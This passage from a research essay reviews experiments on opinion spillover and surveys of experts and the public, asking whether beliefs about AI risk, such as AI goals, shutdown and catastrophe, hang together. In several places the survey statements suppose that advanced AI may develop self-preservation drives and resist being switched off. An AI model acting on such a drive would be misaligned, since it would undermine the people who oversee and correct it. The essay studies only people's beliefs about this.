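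Coppock and Green also concede that the people an article persuades may be unusual. People whose opinions firmly support one another may be hard to persuade on any of them, and someone who doesn't change the targeted opinion cannot show spillover to other opinions.

### Larger changes and closer subjects

One way around this problem is to change many people's beliefs. Coppock and Green repeated an experiment by Kris-Stella Trump and Ariel White, who showed all participants the same data on American income inequality but graphed it in two ways. One graph had a vertical axis running from 0 to 100, which made the increase look small, and the other zoomed in, which made it look large. The zoomed-in graph raised the share of people who believed inequality had increased by 26 percentage points in the original experiment and 23 in the repetition.

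People who think inequality is growing have some reason to think the economic system is less fair. Support for the system fell by 0.18 standard deviations in the original experiment and 0.07 in the repetition, but neither change was statistically significant. Combining the two gives a fall of 0.10, with a margin of error of 0.11. If the graph affected support only by changing people's belief about inequality, support fell by roughly 0.4 standard deviations among those who changed that belief. The experiments are therefore consistent with either a fairly strong link or no link.

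Another experiment tested more closely related issues. Half of the participants read that employers should have the right to refuse to hire gay men and lesbians, and the other half read the same statement about employers with deeply held religious convictions. The religious wording raised agreement by 0.44 points on a seven-point scale, and by 0.41 in a replication with 2,954 people. Coppock and Green then asked four questions about same-sex marriage and school prayer. Answers to these questions correlated with each other and with answers to the first question at roughly 0.3 to 0.7, but the religious wording produced no consistent change in them. The only statistically significant effect was in the opposite direction to the change in the first answer. People who had read the religious wording were 4 percentage points less likely to excuse officials who refuse to issue marriage licences to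 same-sex couples.

This is weak evidence against coherence, because the religious wording may not have changed anyone's mind. A person can consistently think that a devout employer has a stronger claim to an exemption than employers in general. If respondents thought this, the two halves gave different answers because they were asked different questions, and there was no change in belief that could have affected other beliefs.

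### Pointing out the connection

People may fail to revise related opinions only because the connection doesn't occur to them. Coppock and Green tested this with people who had said they wanted a smaller government with fewer services but more spending on education, or the reverse. Between 24 and 30 per cent of participants had contradicted themselves this way. Half of them, chosen at random, then read a message that pointed out the contradiction and asked them about education again.

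The researchers compared answers to the next question, which was about five other areas of spending, from Social Security to foreign aid. On a scale from −1 (cut all five) to 1 (increase all five), the average among people who preferred a smaller government was 0.32 without the message and 0.14 with it. In the repeat experiment, the averages were 0.23 without the message and 0.08 with it. The result for people who preferred a larger government was unclear because too few of them had contradicted themselves.

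People can therefore apply a principle to subjects that nobody has mentioned, once someone has pointed out that they were ignoring it. Coppock and Green suggest that this is why elites hold consistent opinions. In their account, party leaders, interest groups and commentators criticise a politician who strays, and this criticism produces a consistency that private reasoning does not. Coppock and Green did not test the idea on elites.

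The message combined a logical point with mild social pressure, since people dislike looking muddled in front of a questioner. McGuire's students, by contrast, became more consistent over a week although nobody had criticised them. AI researchers have both logical and social reasons to make their beliefs consistent. If a safety researcher who thought catastrophe was likely wrote that shutdown would be easy, colleagues would probably ask how both could be true. The researcher might then revise either view, because the question was a good one or because it was embarrassing.

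*Evaluating Dynamic Constraint in Belief Systems* (Keskintürk, 2025) tested whether information about one issue also changes beliefs about a related one. The 2,414 American participants saw information about income inequality, information about social mobility, or neither. Some of those who saw information also read that experts think the two issues may be linked. The information strongly changed beliefs about the issue it covered but had no detectable effect on beliefs about the other, whether or not participants had read about the possible link.

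Keskintürk had expected the sentence to work, for a reason set out in *Dynamic Constraint and Other Beautiful Lies*. Checking one's other beliefs takes effort, so people should do it only when the inconsistency bothers them enough. In symbols, a person with beliefs ρ₁ and ρ₂ searches when

λ(ρ₁ − ρ₂)² > ck

where λ is how much inconsistency bothers the person, k is the cost of searching memory, and c is a number between 0 and 1 that a reminder makes smaller. Suppose λ is 1, k is 0.05, and both beliefs start at 0.4. A message that moves one of them to 0.6 creates a penalty of 0.04, which is too small to trigger a search unless a reminder cuts the cost by more than a fifth. A message that moves it to 0.7 creates a penalty of 0.09 and needs no reminder. On this account, small changes produce no spillover at all, rather than a little.

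The reminder's failure is only weak evidence against this explanation, because the effects in the groups that read it were in the expected direction but very imprecise. The reminder was also vague. It mentioned a possible link without saying what a person who accepted it should conclude. When Keskintürk later showed people their own answers about inequality and mobility, most judged them consistent, so they saw no conflict to resolve. Many of the others said the issues were complicated.

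Keskintürk also writes that researchers in this field tend not to publish their failed attempts, and decided not to try to publish this one. If that is common, published studies make spillover look more frequent than it is.

### Where changes did spread

Some experiments have found spillover. Coppock and Green cite one by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, in which doorstep conversations about transgender rights also changed opinions on gay rights. Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt (2022), in *Belief system networks can be used to predict where to expect dynamic constraint*, tried to predict where spillover would appear. They ran two experiments with about 3,000 Americans each. In the first wave of each experiment, they measured many attitudes and drew a network in which closely related attitudes are near each other. In the second wave, they tried to change attitudes to terrorism, crime or banking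 in randomly chosen groups.

The messages changed both the attitudes they targeted and other attitudes. Attitudes closer to the target in the network typically changed more, as Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt had predicted from the first wave. Changes in the other attitudes also tended to accompany changes in the targeted one, as expected if one caused the other.

The effects were small. In an interview with Grossmann (2022), *How we connect our political beliefs*, Brandt said that persuasion seldom has large effects and that these were secondary effects of it. Coppock and Green's results could include spillover of this kind, since they averaged over all the other topics, both close to the target and far from it, and their overall interval reaches 6 per cent. The pattern could also arise without coherence, because a message about terrorism may also contain reasons for tougher policing, and messages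 are more likely to contain such reasons for attitudes close to their target.

Brandt gives a reason to expect small effects even when beliefs are tightly connected. In his group's simulations, beliefs that support each other also make each other harder to change. If someone's view of the off switch rests equally on ten other beliefs, a message that shifts one of the ten by 0.4 standard deviations should shift that view by about 0.04. An experiment that changes one belief at a time would then produce similar results whether coherence was strong or absent.

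In the experiments in *When Information Affects Attitudes*, a language model asked participants about an issue they cared about and identified the belief they described as central to their position. Some participants then read a factual argument against that belief, while others read one against a relevant belief they hadn't mentioned. Both kinds of argument weakened the beliefs they targeted for at least a week, but arguments against the central belief changed participants' overall attitudes more, and more durably.

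This is good evidence that some attitudes rest on the reasons people give for them. But it only connects a reason to the conclusion it supports, so it doesn't show that one conclusion in the bundle affects another. For example, someone could want slower development because the off switch might fail, and change that view if the switch proved reliable, without changing their opinion about self-preservation.

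Neuroscience News' *New Model for Predicting Belief Change* describes a study that followed a nationally representative sample through an educational intervention on genetically modified food and childhood vaccines. People whose related beliefs conflicted more at the start were more likely to change them later, and the changes tended to reduce the conflict. The conflicting beliefs included views about what other people thought, so people could reduce the conflict by reasoning or by agreeing with their friends.

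### Links inside a person and correlations across people

Brandt's group also used surveys that followed the same people for years to separate average differences between people from changes within each person over time. The correlations in a one-off survey were almost the same as the correlations between people's ten-year averages. Brandt concludes that correlations from one-off surveys show where a society is divided but are a poor guide to what would happen if one person changed one opinion.

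Suppose the members of one camp average 3 out of 10 on each of two beliefs, and those of another average 7. Each person's answers vary over time around their camp's average with a standard deviation of 1, independently for each belief. If the camps are the same size, the beliefs correlate at 0.8 in any single survey. But when a person's answer on one belief goes up, their answer on the other is equally likely to go up or down. Field's survey of AI experts measured beliefs only once, so it cannot distinguish such a population from one in which the beliefs change together.

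This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the spillover experiments, because Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt built their networks from a whole sample and still predicted which attitudes would change. Correlations across people must therefore contain some information about how attitudes are linked within a person, even if they greatly overstate how strong those links are.

Brandt's group measured the links between opinions more directly by asking people to imagine holding one opinion and say how likely they would then be to hold another. People tended to have similar positions on issues that they rated as connected. Those who knew more about politics, cared more about it or identified more strongly with a side were more likely to group the issues as liberals and conservatives do.

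People can learn these perceived links from others. In another experiment, participants read about an unfamiliar farm subsidy. When they learned which party supported it, they came to see the subsidy as connected to the party and to almost every other issue on the list, though nobody had given them an argument for those connections. AI researchers who say that their beliefs support one another may likewise be reporting a pattern they learned from their camp.

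### Verdicts that reshape the evidence

People also form bundles of beliefs quickly and on their own. Holyoak and Simon (1999), in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, gave students a fictional libel case in written booklets. An investor, Smith, had posted a gloomy message about a software company, and its share price then collapsed. The two sides disagreed on six points, including whether the message was well founded, whether it caused the collapse and whether Smith was vindictive. They also disagreed about whether the internet was more like a newspaper, which is subject to libel law, or a telephone system, which is not.

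The students had rated similar statements separately before they heard about the case. At that stage, only two of the 21 correlations among the six points and the eventual verdict were significantly positive, compared with 20 after the verdict. Of the 48 students in the main analysis, 26 sided with the company and 22 with Smith, and three quarters were highly confident. After the verdict, each group found its own side stronger on all six points.

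Most of this shift took place before the students committed themselves. Some rated the arguments while waiting for another judge's ruling, and their opinions had already become consistent with each other. *Structural Dynamics of Cognition* (Simon and Holyoak, 2002) describes later experiments in which the same thing happened to students who were only memorising the case, preparing to explain it to someone else or expecting more information.

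In another experiment, Holyoak and Simon told 64 students that Smith had a history of either constructive criticism or libelling companies. Of those told about libel, 78 per cent decided for the company, compared with 28 per cent of the others. The history changed ratings of Smith's motive by 4.6 points on a scale from −5 to 5. It changed ratings of the other issues in the case by an average of 1.6 points, or 36 per cent as much, which is far more spillover than Coppock and Green found.

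Much of the spillover may have been ordinary inference. Someone who has libelled companies before is more likely to have written an unfounded message and to have broken a company rule about warning the management. Ratings of the message's truth, its role in the collapse and the rule all changed reliably. Smith's character has no bearing on free speech online or on whether the internet is like a newspaper, and ratings on those two questions did not change reliably when analysed separately. So the spillover was clearest where one belief gave a reason for another, as internal coherence predicts.

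The students' beliefs moved together more than those of Coppock and Green's readers because the students had no settled opinion of the case, all the arguments in front of them, and one question to answer. Someone reading their first long article about AI catastrophe is in a similar position. Coherence could therefore link beliefs while people are forming them, even if later changes to one belief rarely change the others.

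That kind of coherence is not always good reasoning. People should judge a verdict by the evidence, but Holyoak and Simon's students also let the verdict they were leaning towards affect how they judged the evidence. Simon and Read's *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning* uses the same process to explain a wide range of known biases. A reader who is becoming convinced that AI will be catastrophic may start to find the arguments about shutdown stronger than they seemed on their own.

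A small initial difference may also determine which bundle of beliefs a person ends up with. Before they knew of the case, students who later sided with the company already favoured regulating the internet more than the others did (1.96 against −1.09 on the same scale). The difference appeared again in the experiment that varied Smith's history. Among people new to AI risk, a general attitude to regulation or to technology companies could have the same effect.

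The shift may also affect memory. In one experiment, students tried to recall their original ratings a week after giving a verdict. Those who had decided for Smith remembered ratings that favoured him by 1.32 points on average, when the true figure was 0.30. With only 18 students, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that researchers should be careful about asking people what they believed before they joined an AI risk community.

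### Messages about AI

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) changed one belief about AI and measured others. Critics of the AI safety community often say that talk of extinction distracts from problems such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In three experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read either nothing or five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, immediate harms or benefits.

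The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines had mixed effects on ratings of immediate harms.

| Rating of immediate harms | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
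| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they occur (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the rise of 0.18 remained significant after correcting for the number of tests, although the fall of 0.42 came close. The experiments found no consistent sign of distraction. Participants also remained more concerned about immediate harms than existential ones, on both capability and likelihood. The experiments cannot show whether warnings of extinction distract journalists, funders or legislators, who have limited time and money.

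On the capability questions, concern about immediate harms rose half to two thirds as much as concern about catastrophe. The headlines probably affected more than one belief directly, so this large increase may not all be spillover. Anyone who reads that AI could escape human control also learns that AI is powerful, and a powerful technology can do more harm of every kind. A belief in AI's power would then have raised both concerns. Researchers could check this by testing whether the same headlines also raised people's estimates of how much good AI could do.

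The capability question was also imperfect. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that it mixed the likelihood of a harm with its severity, so they added separate questions for the two. The third and largest experiment found almost no spillover on those questions.

None of these questions concerned an AI's goals, its drives or the off switch, so the experiments provide little evidence about the bundle that Field found among experts. They do suggest that the hostility between the safety and ethics communities does not come from a conflict between the two worries, because ordinary people can become more worried about extinction without caring less about bias.

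### What missing spillover would mean for AI risk

Perfectly coherent people may show less spillover than the correlation between their beliefs would suggest. In the worked example, H is the claim that advanced AI will have its own goals. If someone who gives H a probability of 0.1 becomes certain that AI will have self-preservation drives, their belief in those drives rises by 74 percentage points, but their confidence in the off switch falls by only about 15 points, a fifth as much. The ratio is the same for smaller changes, so a message that raised belief in the drives by 10 points should lower confidence in the off switch by 2. For someone who starts at 0.5 on H, the same 10-point rise should lower it by about 4.

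Yet in that imaginary population, the two beliefs correlate perfectly, and people who differ by 10 points on drives differ by about 12 on the switch. A researcher who expected spillover as large as these differences between people would find much less, and might wrongly conclude that reasoning played no part in the correlation. The spillover is small because drives are only indirect evidence about H. A message that raised belief in H itself by 10 points should raise the belief in drives by 6 points and confidence in the switch by 7. Experimenters should therefore target the root belief if they can identify it.

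Coppock and Green's Mechanical Turk result would rule out spillover of 20 per cent, since the upper end of its interval is below 9 per cent, but their elite result would not. The absence of spillover is therefore fairly strong evidence that the public's opinions on those subjects do not depend on one another, and much weaker evidence that the same is true of specialists.

Missing spillover also doesn't show that social influence is at work. If a cautious temperament makes someone doubt the off switch and want slower development, evidence about the switch won't change the temperament, so it won't change the wish for slower development either. We would therefore expect no spillover whether the beliefs share a common cause or were copied as a package. Distinguishing the two explanations requires experiments that change what people know about their group, such as those with parallel worlds.

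The effort of searching memory should matter less for AI researchers than for survey participants. According to the Complexity Science Hub, one recent theory of belief networks holds that inconsistency bothers people only to the extent that they pay attention to it. Researchers who work on AI risk return to the same few questions for years, and their critics point out the inconsistencies they miss. Finding no spillover among these researchers after several months would be stronger evidence against coherence than the same result from members of the public ten minutes after a message.

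Such a study should also measure, for comparison, the belief that AIs could be moral patients. If evidence about the off switch changed participants' views on self-preservation but not on whether AIs could be moral patients, participants would have been responding to what the evidence implies. If it changed both views equally, they might simply have been taking a side.

These experiments need many participants. If a message shifted the targeted belief by 0.25 standard deviations and a fifth of that shift carried over to another belief, the second belief would move by only 0.05 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, an experiment would need about 6,300 people in each of two groups, or fewer if the researchers also measured opinions beforehand. Field's survey of experts had 111 participants. Experiments on experts would therefore need something that changes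 minds far more than an article does, which may be hard to find even for the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and see no connection between extinction scenarios and their own lives.

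## Surveys of which AI beliefs go together among experts and the public

Surveys measure which beliefs people hold together (static constraint), not whether a change in one belief leads to changes in others (dynamic constraint). They can still show whether beliefs correlate only when one bears on the other, and whether people outside the AI risk communities combine the beliefs in the same way.

### Nine statements and two clusters

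Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The list also included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and participants in the ERA fellowship in Cambridge. The fellowship funded the survey and supplied most of its safety researchers. About one in ten of the people emailed replied.

Field used a language model to extract the main objections to AI safety from 42 interviews with AI experts, then turned the top objections into nine statements for the survey. Respondents rated each one from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The survey defined AGI as AI that does better scientific and engineering research than the best human scientists.

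| Statement (shortened) | All who agree | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may be moral patients | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
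| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop self-preservation drives | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

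The safety column probably represents seven people, since every average in it is a multiple of one-seventh. Most of them came through the same fellowship, so they may be more alike than safety researchers in general. With a group this small, a difference of one point from the academics has a margin of error of about 0.9. The industry column seems to represent 14 people. The percentages given for each career fit a total of 86 respondents rather than 111, so about 25 people may not have stated a career.

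Field's diagram connects two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25 and statistically significant. It shows the five of the nine statements with the strongest correlations, along with how soon people wanted AGI. One cluster, "AI as a controllable tool", combines the beliefs that AIs will have no goals, that people can always turn them off and that the risks are overstated. The other, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", combines the beliefs that AIs will have self-preservation drives and that researchers should be concerned.

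Chance alone would produce fewer than one correlation this strong among the 45 possible pairs, so the pattern is unlikely to be an accident. But a correlation of 0.25 means that one belief accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in the other. With a sample of about 100, the true correlation could also plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.4.

The diagram groups statements, so it doesn't show that people fall into two groups. It would look the same whether experts were spread evenly from very sceptical to very worried or split into two opposed camps. To tell which is the case, a researcher would have to count how many people gave each combination of answers.

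### Pairs that reasoning predicts

Field found that seeing AIs as mere tools, trusting that they can be switched off and thinking the risks overstated were correlated, as would be expected if people reasoned from one belief to another. Disagreement between the few safety researchers and everyone else cannot fully explain this result. If people's careers were the only thing connecting their answers, the group averages would imply correlations of only about 0.05 to 0.14 between the three beliefs. The rest of the correlation must come from differences between people in the same line of work, mostly academics.

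That is some evidence for internal coherence, because few of these academics knew the safety literature well. But the beliefs could also have a common cause, such as a general distrust of speculation, or the academics could have copied them from one another or from well-known sceptics.

The industry group leaned towards agreeing with both the statement about tools without drives and the one about self-preservation drives, although the two nearly contradict each other. The group averaged 3.50 on the first and 3.36 on the second. If everyone had treated the statements as exact opposites, the second average would have been 2.50. Some respondents may have thought that nobody will build AIs that advanced, and others may have agreed with whatever sounded plausible.

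Self-preservation drives are central to the safety community's argument, yet the groups barely differed on them. The safety researchers' average was 0.36 points above the academics', compared with gaps of about 1.6 or 1.7 points on the off switch and on whether the risks are overstated. Someone who had adopted the community's beliefs as a package should have adopted this one too. Opinions on whether safety work wastes time did not divide by camp either, since the industry group rejected that statement most firmly.

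The statements that catastrophic risks are overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them are so similar that a correlation between them is not very informative. But 43 per cent of respondents agreed with the first and 77 per cent with the second, so at least a fifth agreed with both. The two views are consistent, since people can exaggerate a real danger. Similarly, at least 19 per cent agreed both that AGI is too far away to worry about and that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. They may have been thinking of catastrophes that don't involve AGI. One respondent wrote that the main danger was gradual damage to society, such as fake news and growing inequality, rather than an AI that turns against people.

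How soon people wanted AGI had one of the strongest correlations with how seriously they took the risk. On the off-switch item, people who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4, and those who never wanted it averaged 1.8. We would expect reasoning to produce only a loose link between these views. The strong correlation could mean that most experts decide about speed mainly by considering safety. It could also mean that the preference came first and made the reassuring or alarming arguments seem stronger, as reaching a verdict did for the students in Holyoak and Simon's study.

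### Pairs that reasoning does not predict

Field writes that support for the idea of AI moral patients was similar across groups and correlated very little with other beliefs. But the safety researchers' average support was 4.29, one point above the academics' 3.29.

Both findings can be true. Because safety researchers made up less than a tenth of the sample, a one-point difference in their average would produce a correlation of only about −0.1 between the belief in moral patients and the view that risks are overstated, which a survey of this size could not distinguish from zero. The weak correlation is therefore weaker evidence against social influence than it first appears. It shows that most experts' views on welfare are not closely related to their views on risk, but safety researchers could still share a view of welfare that other experts don't hold.

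Safety researchers were also 1.17 points more inclined to think that existing methods can produce AGI, a belief that has little bearing on whether people could turn an AGI off. Selection is a plausible explanation, since someone who expects AGI from today's methods has more reason to work on safety. Selection explains their views on moral patients less well, unless people who care about unusual kinds of minds are also drawn to unusual kinds of risk. The safety researchers could equally have picked up both views from colleagues.

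A larger survey suggests that beliefs about moral patients and beliefs about danger may be connected. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) report asking 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024 about AIs that can perceive and feel. Among the researchers, 46 per cent agreed that such AIs would be more dangerous to humanity than AIs without experiences, and 25 per cent disagreed. Among the public, 59 per cent agreed and 14 per cent disagreed.

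Many people therefore see a connection, though they may not all see the same one. Neither group reached a consensus on whether AIs with experiences would treat humanity more morally. If some people think feelings would make an AI more dangerous and others think they would make it kinder, these views could cancel out and leave almost no correlation. Dreksler and colleagues also found both groups divided over whether to protect the welfare of such AIs for their own sake. AI researchers in general seem to have had no common view on AI welfare that newcomers could copy.

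### Familiarity with safety ideas

In Field's survey, the people least concerned about catastrophe were also the least familiar with AI safety terms. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Another was "scalable oversight", methods for supervising AIs that are more capable than their supervisors.

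The abstract states that only 21 per cent of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, but that figure includes only those who knew it well or knew "a fair amount" about it. 63 per cent chose either "heard of it" or "never heard of it", so at least 37 per cent knew a little or more.

People more familiar with instrumental convergence tended to agree less that the risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23. Among people who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15 per cent thought they could always turn AIs off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Safety researchers account for part of that gap, since their average of 1.29 means none of the seven agreed. If all seven knew the term, a little over 20 per cent of the other people who knew it agreed.

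Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. If so, the arguments themselves may be persuasive, which would support the internal coherence explanation. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about safety, and people who join a safety group learn its terms and opinions together. Some experts also expect AI systems to have self-preservation drives without knowing the literature. About half expected such drives, although nearly two thirds knew at most the name of the theory that predicts them.

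The survey also included a small experiment in which respondents read one of four randomly assigned texts and then rated the statements again. The texts were a summary of safety concerns by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a WIRED article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Respondents found Russell's text the most convincing. Concern rose slightly overall, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

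Field takes this as a sign of robust and coherent worldviews, but the experiment was too small to support that conclusion. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text. Even if people's answers were very consistent between ratings, comparing two groups of that size would probably miss an effect smaller than half a standard deviation. The articles in Coppock and Green's experiments changed opinions on the topics they covered by less than that.

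### Who answers surveys about catastrophe

Low response rates are common in this field, and they can distort correlations as well as averages. For a much larger survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues contacted roughly 20,000 people and collected answers from 2,778 researchers in October 2023. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among those contacted but declined to take part after reading the questions, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He thought many of the questions were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective, partly because some required respondents to assume that someone will eventually build a machine that outperforms people at every task.

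Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the survey asked about extinction without saying how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Katja Grace replied that it matters whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them.

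Refusals and omissions like these could affect correlations. In a hypothetical group of 100 researchers, each holds a sceptical or a worried view on each of two questions. Twenty hold mixed views, with 10 sceptical only on the first question and 10 sceptical only on the second.

| Who responds | Sceptical on both | Worried on both | Mixed views | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 40 | 40 | 20 | 0.60 |
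| Three quarters of the consistent sceptics refuse | 10 | 40 | 20 | 0.30 |
| The survey misses half of those with mixed views | 40 | 40 | 10 | 0.78 |

Refusals like Dietterich's could make the beliefs look less closely linked than they are. Leaving out ethics researchers could make them look more closely linked, because some of those researchers hold mixed views. Grace and colleagues found that most of the groups they compared responded at similar rates, but comparing response rates cannot easily detect a difference in opinion between those who reply and those who refuse.

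### Larger surveys of researchers

Most of the researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed were uncertain how human-level AI would turn out, and many thought that both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes were possible. Although 68 per cent thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, 48 per cent of this group gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among those who thought bad outcomes were more likely, 59 per cent gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely good one.

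Their forecasts also depended heavily on wording. They gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but when the question was about every occupation, the date was 2116. These dates should be close, since occupations consist of tasks. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap, though the questions also differed in some other ways. Answers that vary this much with wording will weaken any correlation between beliefs, even among people whose underlying views are coherent.

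Most questions in *Thousands of AI Authors* went to only some of the participants, so the survey is better at showing how common a view is than which views go together. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed an even larger group, more than 4,000 AI researchers, to find out whether public debate reflects their opinions. Its open question, which asked what one thing worried them most about AI, has the same limitation. According to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), 3 per cent named existential risk.

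*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, by Karanam, a member of the survey team, concludes that they are not. The 3 per cent figure cannot establish that, because a person can name only one top worry, and someone who gives extinction a 10 per cent chance may still be more troubled by misinformation, which is already here. In the 2023 survey, between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

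People can expect AGI without fearing AI. In a survey of AI researchers reported by Tech Brew (2025), 51 per cent said that AI research will inevitably lead to AGI, and 24 per cent disagreed. In the same survey, 54 per cent thought AI has more benefits than risks, and only 9 per cent thought the risks were greater. Their most common concern was misinformation, cited by 77 per cent.

Some experts also work on both sides of the supposed divide between safety and ethics. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) consulted 272 specialists on AI risk, who could list several areas of expertise. AIs pursuing goals that conflict with human ones were listed by 46 per cent, governance failure by 57 per cent, lack of transparency by 60 per cent, and lack of capability or robustness by 47 per cent. On average, each expert listed about two of these four.

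### Comparing communities

China seems the most promising place to look for a separate community to compare. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) found that Chinese scholars and policymakers discussed long-term dangers such as deception, self-replication and an intelligence explosion, in which AIs build ever better AIs. An influential minority of scholars also worried about existential risk. One of them, Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, compared AI to nuclear technology and suggested that humanity might have been better off never discovering uranium.

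However, the two countries' researchers are not independent of each other. Zhang co-wrote a 2024 article on extreme AI risks with Hinton and Bengio. Researchers in both countries might therefore share similar worries because the arguments are good, or because the same small group of people spread them. Comparing public statements also cannot show whether the Chinese scholars who fear extinction doubt that the off switch would work.

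Grace and colleagues found that researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected human-level AI significantly sooner than those who took theirs in North America. This difference could help test whether expecting AGI soon leads people to the other beliefs in the bundle. If it does, the researchers educated in Asia should also be more worried about catastrophe and less keen on rapid AI progress. If they are not, something else must connect those beliefs in North America.

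Researchers at leading AI companies and those at universities are easier to compare with each other, though the two groups overlap even more. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they invited, in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than the company researchers. Company researchers may know more about unreleased systems, but they also hear their colleagues' forecasts every day and have a stake in the technology's success.

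Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but they were divided on whether governments should set "red lines" that would trigger a major response. Almost all favoured more transparency. As the logic of the beliefs suggests, views on policy were less closely tied to views on risk than the strong link between them in the survey of 111 experts would imply.

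Audiences can also hold different views before they hear a speaker. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people at a Harvard University talk, asked before it began, gave AI an average probability of 50.5 per cent of causing human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment. The average in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 16.2 per cent. The wording and dates differed, but a gap this large probably also reflects selection, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to attend such an event.

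### Different forecasts, similar reasoning

In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked American adults and Anthropic staff mostly the same questions. Ninety-one per cent of the staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of the adults. Over half of the staff, but only 5 per cent of American workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by then.

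Yet in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was similarly strong. As in the worked example, internal coherence predicts this pattern when two groups disagree about how capable AI will become but reason alike about the consequences.

*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean-language summary of the study, reports that the 10,980 adults came from an opt-in online panel and were weighted to match the population, while the 1,334 staff answered an unweighted internal poll. In a repeat survey of 7,613 adults a month later, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery rose from 39 to 44 per cent, but the economic growth implied by the typical respondent's answers barely changed.

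The similar link does not prove similar reasoning. Pessimism could be a common cause, since a pessimist may give gloomy answers about both their own job and everyone else's. Anthropic staff also read much of the same news about automation as other Americans. And the connection between losing work and unemployment is unusually obvious, so people who agree about it might still disagree about whether a capable AI would resist being switched off.

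Similar forecasts can go with different policy views. Dreksler and colleagues found that researchers and the public did not differ significantly in when they expected AIs to have experiences. But 41 per cent of the public agreed that developers should never choose to build such AIs, compared with 17 per cent of the researchers. Something other than the forecast, perhaps values or trust in developers, must account for the difference.

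### Whether the public's worries rise together

*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reports that 52 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life in June 2026, up from 37 per cent in 2021. Almost all of the increase came between 2022 and 2023. The survey question covers all kinds of concern together, so the results cannot show whether fear of catastrophe rose along with fear of present harms.

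When asked more specific questions, people seem to worry most about present and familiar harms. In a late 2025 poll of nearly 52,000 Americans (Anthropic, 2026), 64 per cent feared job losses and 56 per cent feared becoming mentally dependent on AI. Respondents also worried far more often about criminals, governments or terrorists misusing AI than about AI acting on its own, according to 新智元's Chinese-language report on the poll, *Anthropic 5.2万人调查大曝光！美国人对AI已达成共识* (2026).

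Someone who fears unemployment more than losing control of AI could still fear both more than other people do. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments found no consistent sign that one worry reduces the other, and believing that AI is powerful could increase both.

In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts predicted that losses from cybercrime in 2031 would be roughly 52 per cent higher if AI progresses rapidly than if it progresses slowly. Some also argued that rapid progress would strengthen surveillance and censorship, making authoritarian government more likely. Asking people for a forecast under two assumptions measures how their beliefs connect more directly than correlating one person's answers with another's. Researchers could ask about the off switch in the same way, first on the assumption that AIs will have goals and then on the assumption that they will not.

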